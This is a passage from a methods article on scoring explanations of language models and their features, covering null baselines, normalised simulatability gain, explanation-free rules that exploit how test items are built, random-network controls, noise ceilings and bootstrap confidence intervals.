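M's explanations look twice as good as N's against the first null and much worse against the other two. On M, the simulator with the explanation is 41 points more accurate than the first null, but 40 of those points come from seeing the original answer. On N, the gain is 12 points, and 8 of them come from the explanation.

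The constant guess in the last row tests whether the predictions are better than always guessing the model's most common answer, which neither version of the unaided simulator can test. Mayne and colleagues do not report such a null. They required each group of similar cases to contain a mix of correct answers, but that does not balance the model's own answers, because a model that always answers "yes" will do so whatever the correct answer is.

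Using a constant guess as the baseline could reverse the conclusion for Qwen 3 0.6B. Simulators given its explanations predicted 69.5% of its answers. Always guessing its most common answer in each dataset would be more accurate if that answer made up more than 69.5% of its answers on average. "Almost always" suggests a share well above that. At 90%, the skill score would be (69.5 − 90)/(100 − 90), or about −2.

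However, the fairest null depends on the claim being tested. The explanation "I nearly always answer yes" would be true of M and useful to anyone unfamiliar with M. It could raise a simulator's accuracy to 95%, yet it would score zero against the constant guess. The constant guess suits the claim that explanations reveal how a model's answers depend on the question, but the unaided simulator is a better null for the claim that they give a newcomer information about the model.

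The unaided simulators also tended to predict changes that did not occur, which made them easier to beat. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% of the time with one. The other four simulators made this mistake less often, and explanations reduced it for them too. Part of the NSG therefore comes from explanations making simulators less likely to predict a change.

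### Explanations written by other models

Explanations might help simulators without containing anything that only the model could know, because a simulator might learn which attributes matter from any plausible argument for the same answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They included up to three of the top models from each family.

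| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Advantage, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better than another model's in all five families, and every 95% interval for the advantage excludes zero. But the other model's explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the self-explanations' NSG, so simulators could get most of their gain from a model with no access to the original model's reasoning.

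This comparison is stricter than the main test because it uses another model's explanation as the null. Both NSGs start from the same unaided accuracy, so they can be converted to a score against the new null. GPT-5's own explanations leave the simulator with 64.1% of its unaided errors, and the other models' explanations leave it with 68.3%, so the skill score is 1 − 64.1/68.3, or about 0.06. The same calculation gives about 0.03 for Gemma 3, and the other families fall in between.

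One pair of explanations shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and education. The counterfactual employee had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly when they read that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

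Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outside observer cannot get from its questions and answers. The written reasoning that many of these models produce before they answer may contribute to the advantage but cannot fully explain it, because the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still have an advantage, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept theirs with reasoning turned off. The Gemma 3 advantage is the smallest, though, and it falls from 1.7 to 0.8 points when the comparison includes all four Gemma models.

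The result does not show that models observe their own decision-making. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that a model may instead have learned facts about itself during training. An even simpler account would fit the employee example. A model with particular opinions about why people leave their jobs will mention them in its explanation and apply them again to the next employee, without needing any insight into how it reached its first answer.

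The comparison also may not have used the same simulators on both sides. According to the main text, the researchers left out simulators related to either the model or the outside explainer. But when the explanation comes from another model, the formula in the appendix leaves out only simulators related to the explainer. If they followed the formula, the two NSGs were calculated with different sets of simulators, which could account for part of a difference as small as two points.

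The advantage of self-knowledge disappeared in another test, which gave the outside model more information. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change its own behaviour, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when the two models swapped roles. The outside models in the NSG study had no such training, so their disadvantage might shrink if they were given enough of the other model's past answers, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

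### How the strength of the simulator changes the null

When the null is an unaided simulator, a better simulator is also a stronger null, as the results for the five simulators in the NSG study show. The NSG column comes from each simulator's average accuracies over all the models it predicted.

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain, points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
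| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The two strongest simulators gained less than half as many points from explanations as the other three, and normalising only narrows the gap. Without explanations, Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemma-3-27B with them, and more accurate than the other two weak simulators with them. If unaided Gemini 3 Flash were the null for every simulator, Qwen3-32B's NSG would fall from 34% to −12%. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two strongest simulators come from about a sixth as many predictions as those for the other three.

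The ranking of the 18 models depends less on the choice of simulator. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.75 across the five simulators. A weak simulator can therefore be good enough for comparing models, even when it exaggerates how much their explanations would help a stronger reader.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found a similar effect with yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Its null is the same simulator without the explanation. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker simulator by about 0.31 on average and that of a stronger one by about 0.15, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the simulator.

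The null also affected which test questions seemed most informative. The study compared several ways of changing the original question, including adding background facts. On questions with added facts, the stronger simulator was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. The weaker one was right 40.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. This figure may include cases where the simulator declined to answer, since the study reports separately how often simulators guessed. If so, some of the weaker simulator's improvement could come from explanations that only made it guess more often, and a coin-flip null would help separate that part.

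### What the simulator could not see

A null can also be weak because the simulator lacks information that the explanation happens to supply. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The null was GPT-5-mini without the explanation.

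The model wrote some explanations as reasoning before it answered and others as justifications afterwards. A third kind came from an attribution method, which identified the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the answer. This table gives the range across the three models, counting a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Gain over the unaided simulator, points |
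|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The paper describes the simulator as seeing the passage in both conditions, but the prompts in its appendix contain the two questions and the model's first answer, without the passage. If those prompts are complete, the simulator without an explanation had to answer from memory, while an explanation that quoted the passage gave the simulator part of the text. That would favour explanations that contain more of the passage, whatever they reveal about the model. A simulator with the passage but no explanation would be a fairer null.

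Hong and Roth ran two checks that help separate these effects. In the first, which used only one of the three models, Llama-3-8B, they replaced the most influential sentence with a random one from the passage. Random sentences improved accuracy by 4.5 points, while the sentences chosen by the attribution method improved it by 16.9. Most of the 16.9-point gain therefore depended on choosing the right sentence, although a sentence that matters for the answer may also be more useful for answering related questions.

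The second check gave the simulator another model's reasoning, which produced 79% to 98% of the gain from the model's own reasoning, so most of the benefit again did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. On a more lenient measure that credits partly matching words, reasoning from Mistral-7B predicted Qwen2.5-7B's answers slightly better than Qwen's own did. Hong and Roth conclude that the reasoning mainly conveys information about the task and, to a lesser extent, information specific to the model. The high score is therefore much better evidence that the reasoning helps a simulator than that it describes how the model works.

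In *Would this change your answer?*, the apparent effect of training also depends on the null. Models trained to predict the effects of edits to a prompt did better than their untrained versions in every test, but about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which made the same predictions by reading the transcripts. The training worked, but the results give little reason to ask the trained model instead of a strong outside reader.

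## Checking whether the score can be earned without the explanation

A strong simulator can often predict a model's answers without an explanation because it understands the questions. In tests of feature explanations, a rule that does not use the meaning of the test items may do even better, because the way researchers build the items can reveal the answers. Comparing the simulator with a constant prediction does not show this.

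### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers usually score explanations of features with one of three tests. The first is simulation, which OpenAI used for neurons. It measures the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a set of passages.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, added cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the simulator is given whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the simulator judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulator would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation.

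The same explanation can score well on one test and poorly on another. An explanation beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the simulator recognised the marked verbs, but only 0.43 on detection because the description was too vague to show which passages activate the feature. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which also required predicting which parts of an address activate the feature.

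Scores also depend on which passages the evaluator chooses. Most features are inactive on nearly all text, so simulation tests usually mix the passages that activate a feature most strongly with random ones. Paulo and colleagues note that this introduces bias but makes the scores less noisy for the same cost. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower on random passages alone than on the mixture.

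Detection and fuzzing can be scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive items the simulator accepts and the share of negative items it rejects. A simulator that always gives the same answer has one share at 1 and the other at 0, so it scores 0.5. If the null is such a constant simulator, any balanced accuracy above 0.5 looks like evidence for the explanation.

### When the test items reveal the answer

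An explanation can score well against a constant null even when the order of the prompts is enough to predict the behaviour. Suppose the evaluator always lists behaviour A's prompts with the lowest probabilities of "yes" first. A rule that predicts 0 for the first half of any list and 1 for the second half would have an FVE of 0.50 on A. A rule that predicts 0.2 and then 0.8 would make the same predictions as A's simulator. The explanation scored 0.90 against the mean, but it would score 0 against this rule.

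An explanation-free rule predicts the right answers from how the evaluator built the test items, without using the explanation or the words of the passage. It may use an item's place in a list, a token's position in its passage or the number of marks.

In a preprint, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried such rules on data from public tools. The largest test used Neuronpedia, a website that stores explanations of features and the results of fuzzing tests. Chen drew 500 features at random from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small and collected 1,001 fuzzing runs on them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B were the simulators in all but one run.

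Each run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that do not. Neuronpedia cuts the activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the centre token in 91.3% of them. The fuzzing code then marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum, and these tokens almost always include the centre. In the non-activating passages, the code marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions, but it uses the same random seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every passage and almost never on the centre.

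The rule "yes if the centre token carries a mark" has a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on these items. The language models, which were given both the explanation and the text, averaged 0.838. A rule based only on the number of marks reached 0.969, because the non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones have 1.9.

These figures rely on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the current version of the fuzzing code and inferred that this version produced the stored runs. A wrong seed would change only the positions of the marks in non-activating passages, so it would not affect the counting rule. When Chen made those positions uniformly random, in a check added after seeing the data, the centre rule's balanced accuracy fell to 0.880 and its lead over the language models was no longer statistically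 significant.

Other tools give away the answer in other ways:

| Test items | Explanation-free rule | Rule's score | Language models' score | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 (fuzzing) | Centre token carries a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 | Planned, on rebuilt marks |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 (fuzzing) | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 | Planned, on rebuilt marks |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 (fuzzing) | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 | Planned, on rebuilt marks |
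| delphi (fuzzing) | Position 24 carries no mark | 0.978 | None stored | Planned, on items Chen built |
| OpenAI's neurons (simulation) | First five sequences activate the neuron | 0.227 | 0.160 | Post hoc |

The last row gives correlations and the others give balanced accuracies. "Planned" means Chen wrote down the analysis before running it, and "post hoc" means Chen chose it after seeing the data.

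The Gemma result covers only 27 runs on 12 features. Those passages are 127 tokens long and the strongest activation can be anywhere, so the centre rule does little better than chance (0.552). The number of marks still reveals the answer, however. The current code in delphi, the open-source library that Paulo and colleagues released, always marks position 24 of a non-activating passage. Chen also found that, for each feature, delphi had already used 10 of its 50 test passages to write the explanation. This overlap could raise the score of an explanation that merely describes the passages it came from.

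SAEBench also centres its passages, but it shows them without marks for detection, so a rule that reads marks has nothing to work with.

### How much a rule can score

Chen gives a formula for the highest balanced accuracy that any rule based only on the marks can reach:

highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance between the marks on positive and negative items, is the largest difference in how often any set of mark patterns occurs in the two groups. In delphi, all the negative items have a mark at position 24, compared with 4.3% of the positive items. For a rule that uses only this position, TV is 1 − 0.043 = 0.957, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is zero and any rule that uses only the marks has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5.

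A similar calculation works for simulation. Take 25 passages of 17 tokens. The feature activates with a value of 1 on the centre token of 20 passages and nowhere else. A rule that predicts 1 on every centre token and 0 on the rest has a correlation of

√((1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²))

Here π is the share of tokens in the centre (1/17), and κ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean (0.4/0.8 = 0.5). The centre rule therefore scores 0.89 without any knowledge of the feature. Real features often activate on neighbouring tokens too, which lowers the score. On the 500 GPT-2 features, the rule averaged 0.732.

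The rule for OpenAI's data uses the order of the sequences in OpenAI's files, which put the five that most strongly activate each neuron before all the others. On 400 neurons from the largest version of GPT-2, predicting 1 throughout those five sequences and 0 elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160 on the same data, and the rule beat them on 287 neurons. The rule predicts the same value for every token in a sequence, so its score comes only from telling sequences apart. GPT-4 did not see the order, so the result does not suggest that it used this cue.

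### Why the two scores are clearer than their ratio

With the centre rule as the null, the language models' balanced accuracy on the GPT-2 features converts to a skill score of

1 − (1 − 0.838) / (1 − 0.979) = 1 − 0.162/0.021 ≈ −6.7

The negative sign correctly shows that the rule did better. We can learn little about the language models from the size of the score, because the null's error of 0.021 is so small. Using the counting rule instead of the centre rule gives a score of −4.2, and using the centre rule with randomly placed marks gives −0.35. The models' answers are the same in all three cases.

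A skill score of −6.7 also doesn't show whether the simulators can do the task. A simulator that guessed at random would get the same score against a rule with a balanced accuracy of 0.935. Reporting the simulators' 0.838 beside the rule's 0.979 shows that the simulators were well above chance and that a rule could beat them without an explanation. Chen recommends reporting both the simulator's score and the best explanation-free rule's score on the same items.

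### Whether the simulators used the cues

A rule's high score shows that a simulator could succeed without the explanation, but not that it did. To find out, Chen looked for items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The first 50 features in the autoencoder had only 16 such items for each of the three simulators. On 11 of these, the feature was active but the centre had no mark, and each simulator correctly accepted nine or ten. The other five had a misleading mark on the centre, and every simulator rejected all five. These few items give no sign that the simulators followed the centre cue.

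It is less clear whether the simulators used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was also more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but this could also be because features that activate sharply are easier for both.

Chen then built test items without the position cue. For 49 features, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and added an equal number of random windows. The centre rule's correlation fell to 0.003. Even the single position that worked best across all the features, chosen afterwards, scored only 0.015.

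The main simulator was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. It scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Jev therefore needed the right explanation to do well. The answers are unlikely to have been in its training data, because Chen computed the activations for the study.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also used the explanations, scoring 0.194 with the real ones and 0.019 with shuffled ones. But Chen could not distinguish Llama's score from the 0.171 scored by a rule that uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature. That gives the rule an unfair advantage, so failing to beat it is weaker evidence against Llama than failing to beat a rule chosen in advance would be.

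Shuffling the explanations tests whether the score depends on them, but not whether a simple rule could score higher without them. On the original Neuronpedia snippets, Jev kept only 6% of its score when it read shuffled explanations, so it was using the real ones. Yet it scored 0.478 with the real explanations, while the centre rule scored 0.720 without any.

A simulator trained on data with such cues may depend on them more heavily. Chen trained a small language model on the snippets of 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature, then tested it on 100 new features. The model scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. The version trained without explanations still received the snippets as input, so it may have learned which words tend to activate features as well as where the strongest activation usually falls. On the natural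 windows, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

Blanking out the explanations gave a different impression. When Chen did this at test time, the model trained with explanations kept just 12% of its score, which did not meet the planned criterion for relying on a shortcut. But this model had never seen a blank explanation, so it may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. Training a second model without explanations avoids that problem.

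### Whether the cue changes the ranking of features

Inflation may do little harm if it raises all features' scores about equally and preserves their order. Chen planned a test of this before comparing Jev's scores on the original snippets with those on the natural windows. Chen would count the inflation as harmful if the snippet scores followed the centre rule's scores more closely than the natural-window scores.

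The cue was present in the snippet scores, but the test did not show that it had reordered the features. The snippet scores had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the natural-window scores. The difference was −0.221, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.06, which includes zero.

The test covered one simulator and 49 features from one autoencoder. Chen also had no real data in which a cue was known to have changed the ranking, so nobody knows how well the test would detect such a change. On artificial rankings, the test began to detect harm only when the centre rule made up about 60% of the mixture that determined the scores, so it could have missed a smaller reordering.

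The average score did fall, from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the natural windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. Chen added this comparison afterwards. The snippets are shorter and include a larger share of activating passages, so the position cue may not account for the whole drop. Differences in average score matter whenever someone compares scores from two tools.

Removing a cue does not guarantee a reliable ranking of features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored the same features repeatedly with different random draws of activating examples. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

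### Null models and null predictors

Even an explanation that beats every rule on well-built items may not describe anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights and scored explanations of the resulting features. They compared trained Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several randomised versions of each.

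The main measure was fuzzing, scored by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the simulator ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the largest.

Features of random networks can be easy to explain because they often respond to a single word. One feature in an untrained network responded to "papers" whether the passage was about abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. A network with random weights still receives the same input vector each time a word appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature that picks out the word.

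As a control, Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by giving a trained network a new random vector every time a word occurred. The fuzzing scores fell to near chance. The scoring method was the same, so the simulator's high scores on the random networks probably did not come from the marks alone.

Another measurement did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in random networks still responded to only one or a few. High average explanation scores do not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models, and they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks.

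The random network in this study is a null model, a randomised version of the network or autoencoder to which researchers apply the whole method of explaining and scoring. This tests whether a high score is evidence that training produced the features, whereas a null predictor is used to test whether the explanation helps to predict the behaviour.

For example, the explanation "the word 'papers'" could predict the untrained network's feature almost perfectly. It would correctly receive a high skill score against the mean, the centre rule and a shuffled explanation, but this score would not show that the network had learned a concept.

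The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. Paulo and colleagues applied an autoencoder with entirely random weights to a trained language model. Its features had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with about 0.75 for trained autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues used partly random autoencoders, which came much closer to fully trained ones.

### How to run the check

The check has four steps:

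1. Name the rules before looking at any scores. Each rule should use something the construction of the items might reveal, such as the position of the strongest activation, the places or number of marks, or the order of the passages. A rule chosen afterwards can still expose a problem, but its score will be too high if the researcher picked it because it happened to do well.
2. Run the rules on the same items as the simulator, with the same measure, and report the best rule's score beside the simulator's.
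3. Give the simulator shuffled explanations on those items. If its score stays well above chance, it can succeed without the right explanation. Chen counts a score as evidence for an explanation only if it beats every rule and if shuffling brings it down to the best rule's level or below.
4. If a rule wins, repair the items and run all the checks again.

The repair depends on the cue. Cutting passages at random positions removes the centre cue. For fuzzing, Chen proposes copying the marks from a randomly chosen activating passage onto each non-activating passage, with the same mix of passage lengths in both groups. The number and positions of the marks would then have the same distribution in both groups. Chen derived this method mathematically but did not build or test any items with it.

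A repair can also move the cue instead of removing it. Chen joined four snippets into longer passages, so the strongest activations were no longer at the centre of the whole passage but were still at the centre of each snippet. A rule that predicted an activation at each of those centres scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

New items need correct activations as well as new positions. Chen first recomputed activations without the special token that belongs at the start of GPT-2's input, and the results had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's values. Adding the token raised the correlation to 0.978. Without the token, most of the activation was on the first word of each passage, which would have created a new position cue.

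## Setting the top of the scale and handling small denominators

The top of the scale has so far mostly been perfect prediction. This is impossible when the model under study samples its answers, because no explanation lets a simulator predict the outcome of a random draw. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes training models on how well a simulator predicts their sampled behaviour, gives the example of a model that says it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the model refuses a random 90% of such prompts, even the best predictor will be wrong on the other 10%.

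*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this variation "prediction noise". Fixing the random seed or lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, makes the answers repeatable. But Wang calls both methods brittle because they work only on the exact same model. Lowering the temperature also changes the model's average behaviour, so the evaluator tests something slightly different from what users see.

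### The best attainable loss

Suppose a model answers "yes" to an item with probability p. The best single guess is the more likely answer, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Averaging this probability over the items gives the lowest attainable 0–1 error. The lowest expected Brier score on an item is p(1 − p).

The ceiling is the score that the best possible predictor would get if the evaluator treated the best loss as zero:

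ceiling = (L_null − L_best) / L_null

Behaviours A and B have so far been probabilities, but the evaluator could instead record one sampled answer per prompt. The null for 0–1 error then always gives the same answer, and the null for the Brier score always predicts the mean. The expected losses in this case are as follows.

| Behaviour and loss | Null | With explanation | Best attainable | Ceiling | Skill |
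|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0–1 error | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A, Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| B, 0–1 error | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Undefined |
| B, Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0474 | 0.0470 | 0.011 | 0.20 |

The Brier scores give the same skill as before, 0.90 and 0.20, because sampling adds the same amount to all three losses. If the evaluator had assumed a best loss of zero, A's explanation would have scored only 0.36.

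On 0–1 error, A's simulator does as well as any predictor can, because it always picks the likelier answer even though its probabilities are each off by 0.1. For B, no predictor can beat always guessing "no", so the formula divides zero by zero. The Brier score does leave a gap between the baseline and the best possible score for B, but it is only 0.0005. An evaluator would need about 1,500 sampled answers before the estimated gap was two standard errors above zero.

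### Estimating the ceiling from repeated runs

The evaluator rarely knows p, but can estimate it by asking the model the same question several times and taking the share of "yes" answers. The average of min(p, 1 − p) across questions then gives the best attainable error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes this method for image labels, where the repeated answers come from different people.

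This estimate is too low on average, because the evaluator treats whichever answer happened to be more common in those runs as the more likely one. If the model says "yes" to an item 60% of the time, the best predictor is wrong 40% of the time. The estimate from five runs averages 0.30, and the estimate from a single run is always zero. With 50 runs, the average estimate is within 0.01 of the truth. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that the number of answers per item sets a limit on this bias.

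A best loss that is too low makes the ceiling too high and the explanation's score too low. An evaluator can check for this by using some runs to find the likelier answer and fresh runs to score it. On the 60% item, an answer chosen from five runs would be wrong on an average of 46% of fresh runs, because the five runs sometimes favour the less likely answer. That estimate is too high, and choosing and scoring the answer on the same runs gives one that is too low on average, so the true value of 0.40 lies between the two averages.

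Neuroscientists use the same method and call it a noise ceiling. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* scores models that predict brain activity recorded in a scanner. It divides each model's correlation with the recordings by the correlation a perfect model could reach, which it estimates from how well repeated recordings agree.

### Two nearly equal scores that separate

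Mayne and colleagues estimated ceilings for two of the models in their study of normalised simulatability gain (NSG). They had Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B answer all the counterfactual questions many times, then calculated the accuracy of an oracle that always predicts the model's most likely answer to each question.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators' error without explanations | 28.8% | 29.0% |
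| Simulators' error with explanations | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| Oracle's error | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| NSG | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Ceiling on NSG | 77.8% | 91.0% |
| NSG divided by ceiling | 46% | 38% |

The oracle's errors can be calculated from the published ceilings and the simulators' unaided errors. Qwen departs from its usual answer more than twice as often as Gemma does, so its ceiling is lower. Qwen's explanations achieve 46% of the possible gain and Gemma's achieve 38%, although the two NSGs are less than a point apart.

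The division is legitimate because both NSG and its ceiling have the null's loss as their denominator:

NSG / ceiling = [(L_null − L_expl) / L_null] ÷ [(L_null − L_best) / L_null] = (L_null − L_expl) / (L_null − L_best)

L_null cancels, leaving the general skill score. This works only if both fractions use the same null on the same items, so a ceiling measured on one set of questions can't be used to correct an NSG measured on another.

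The 95% intervals for the two NSGs overlap almost completely. After dividing their endpoints by the ceilings, the intervals are 43% to 48% for Qwen and 36% to 41% for Gemma, and they no longer overlap. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the ceilings as exact. But for the two models to tie, Qwen's ceiling would have to be about 93% instead of 77.8%, meaning Qwen would have departed from its usual answer on 2% of questions instead of 6.4%.

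Randomness accounts for about a third of the errors that remained after the simulators read the explanations for Qwen (6.4 of 18.6 points) and about a seventh for Gemma (2.6 of 18.9). Mayne and colleagues also conclude that most of the shortfall has another cause. The oracle is also a high standard, because it knows the most likely answer to every question. Even an entirely accurate explanation of one patient's diagnosis may not be enough to predict what the model will say about the next patient, so a score of 100% may be unattainable even after the correction.

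### Randomness that the explanation could have reported

Dividing by the ceiling avoids penalising an explanation for the model's inconsistency. One objection is that a good explanation would have mentioned that inconsistency. Mayne and colleagues write that a perfectly faithful model should report any uncertainty in its explanation, and that they never see this in practice. Their appendix contains a near-exception, in which GPT-5.2 was given two crashes that each killed five people and explained that it had picked one "arbitrarily". The NSG test could not credit this explanation, because checking whether the choice was arbitrary would require asking the model again.

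*SelfReflect* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a written summary conveys the range of answers a model might give. It tests 20 language models and concludes that honest summaries are possible when the model's answers are explicitly sampled first.

Whether reporting uncertainty can improve an explanation's score depends on the loss. Under 0–1 error, if a model says "yes" 60% of the time, a simulator will predict "yes" and be wrong 40% of the time whether it reads "I lean towards yes, about 60 to 40" or "definitely yes". With this loss, the correction therefore adjusts only for errors that no explanation could have prevented.

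Log loss separates the two. The first simulator can report 0.6, which gives the lowest attainable expected loss, 0.67 nats. If the second reports 0.95, its expected loss is 1.23 nats. Subtracting the lowest attainable loss removes the penalty for the randomness itself but keeps the penalty for an explanation that hides it. An evaluator who wants explanations to disclose uncertainty should therefore ask simulators for probabilities and compare them with repeated answers. Mayne and colleagues suggest such an extension.

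The uncorrected score is still worth reporting because someone who uses the explanations to predict a model's behaviour is exposed to all of the model's errors, including the random ones. For that person, Qwen's and Gemma's explanations are about equally useful. The corrected score better measures how much of the predictable part of a model's behaviour its explanations convey. On its own, however, it can be misleadingly high for an erratic model, because a low ceiling is easier to reach.

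### When the null is already close to the ceiling

A skill score becomes unstable when the null leaves little error to remove. If the best loss is zero, correcting one more prediction raises the score by 1 divided by the number of errors the null makes. In a test of 200 items, one item moves the score by 0.10 if the null is 95% accurate (10 errors), but by about 0.017 if it is 70% accurate (60 errors).

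A ceiling below 100% makes the problem worse by shrinking the denominator. If the best attainable accuracy is 97%, only four items separate it from the 95% null, and each item changes the skill score by 0.25. The simulators' score of −6.7 in Chen's fuzzing data came from a denominator about as small.

Mayne and colleagues note that the variance of NSG grows as its denominator shrinks, and they advise choosing simulators, questions and datasets with this in mind. In their results for Gemma 3 12B, the 95% interval for NSG is 5.4 points wide over all seven datasets and 27.5 points wide on Moral Machines alone. Having a seventh of the items would alone widen the interval to about 14 points, so something else, possibly a smaller denominator, roughly doubled it.

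### Confidence intervals

The usual tool for a score like this is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test items, with replacement, and recomputes the score on each. It takes five steps:

1. Record three losses for every item: the null's, the simulator's with the explanation, and the best attainable.
2. Draw items with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, always keeping an item's three losses together.
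3. Recompute the numerator and denominator from that sample, and divide.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for the score, and the middle 95% of the denominators is the interval for the denominator.
5. If the denominator's interval comes near zero, report the raw difference L_null − L_expl with its own interval instead of the ratio.

Keeping the losses together matters because hard items tend to be hard for every predictor, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions. Comparing two models as though they had answered different questions can detect differences no smaller than about 11 percentage points. Pairing their answers to each question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

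Wang points out that the spread between runs on the same items captures only prediction noise and misses the chance variation in which questions are in the test. Measuring that spread therefore can't replace resampling the items.

#### Items that belong together

Items that share a source are not independent, so the evaluator should draw whole groups. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), for example, compares conditions on 154 items built from 24 source tables, and it draws whole tables with all their items. For explanations of features, the evaluator would draw passages instead of tokens.

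Grouping can matter even in a very large test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard correction, which multiplies the number of items needed by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average group size and ICC is the correlation between items in the same group. The study applies this correction to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. An ICC of 0.005 would multiply the number of questions needed by 5.3. In 99.9% of the bootstrap samples, five or six of the nine comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten needed more questions after the correction than the benchmark has.

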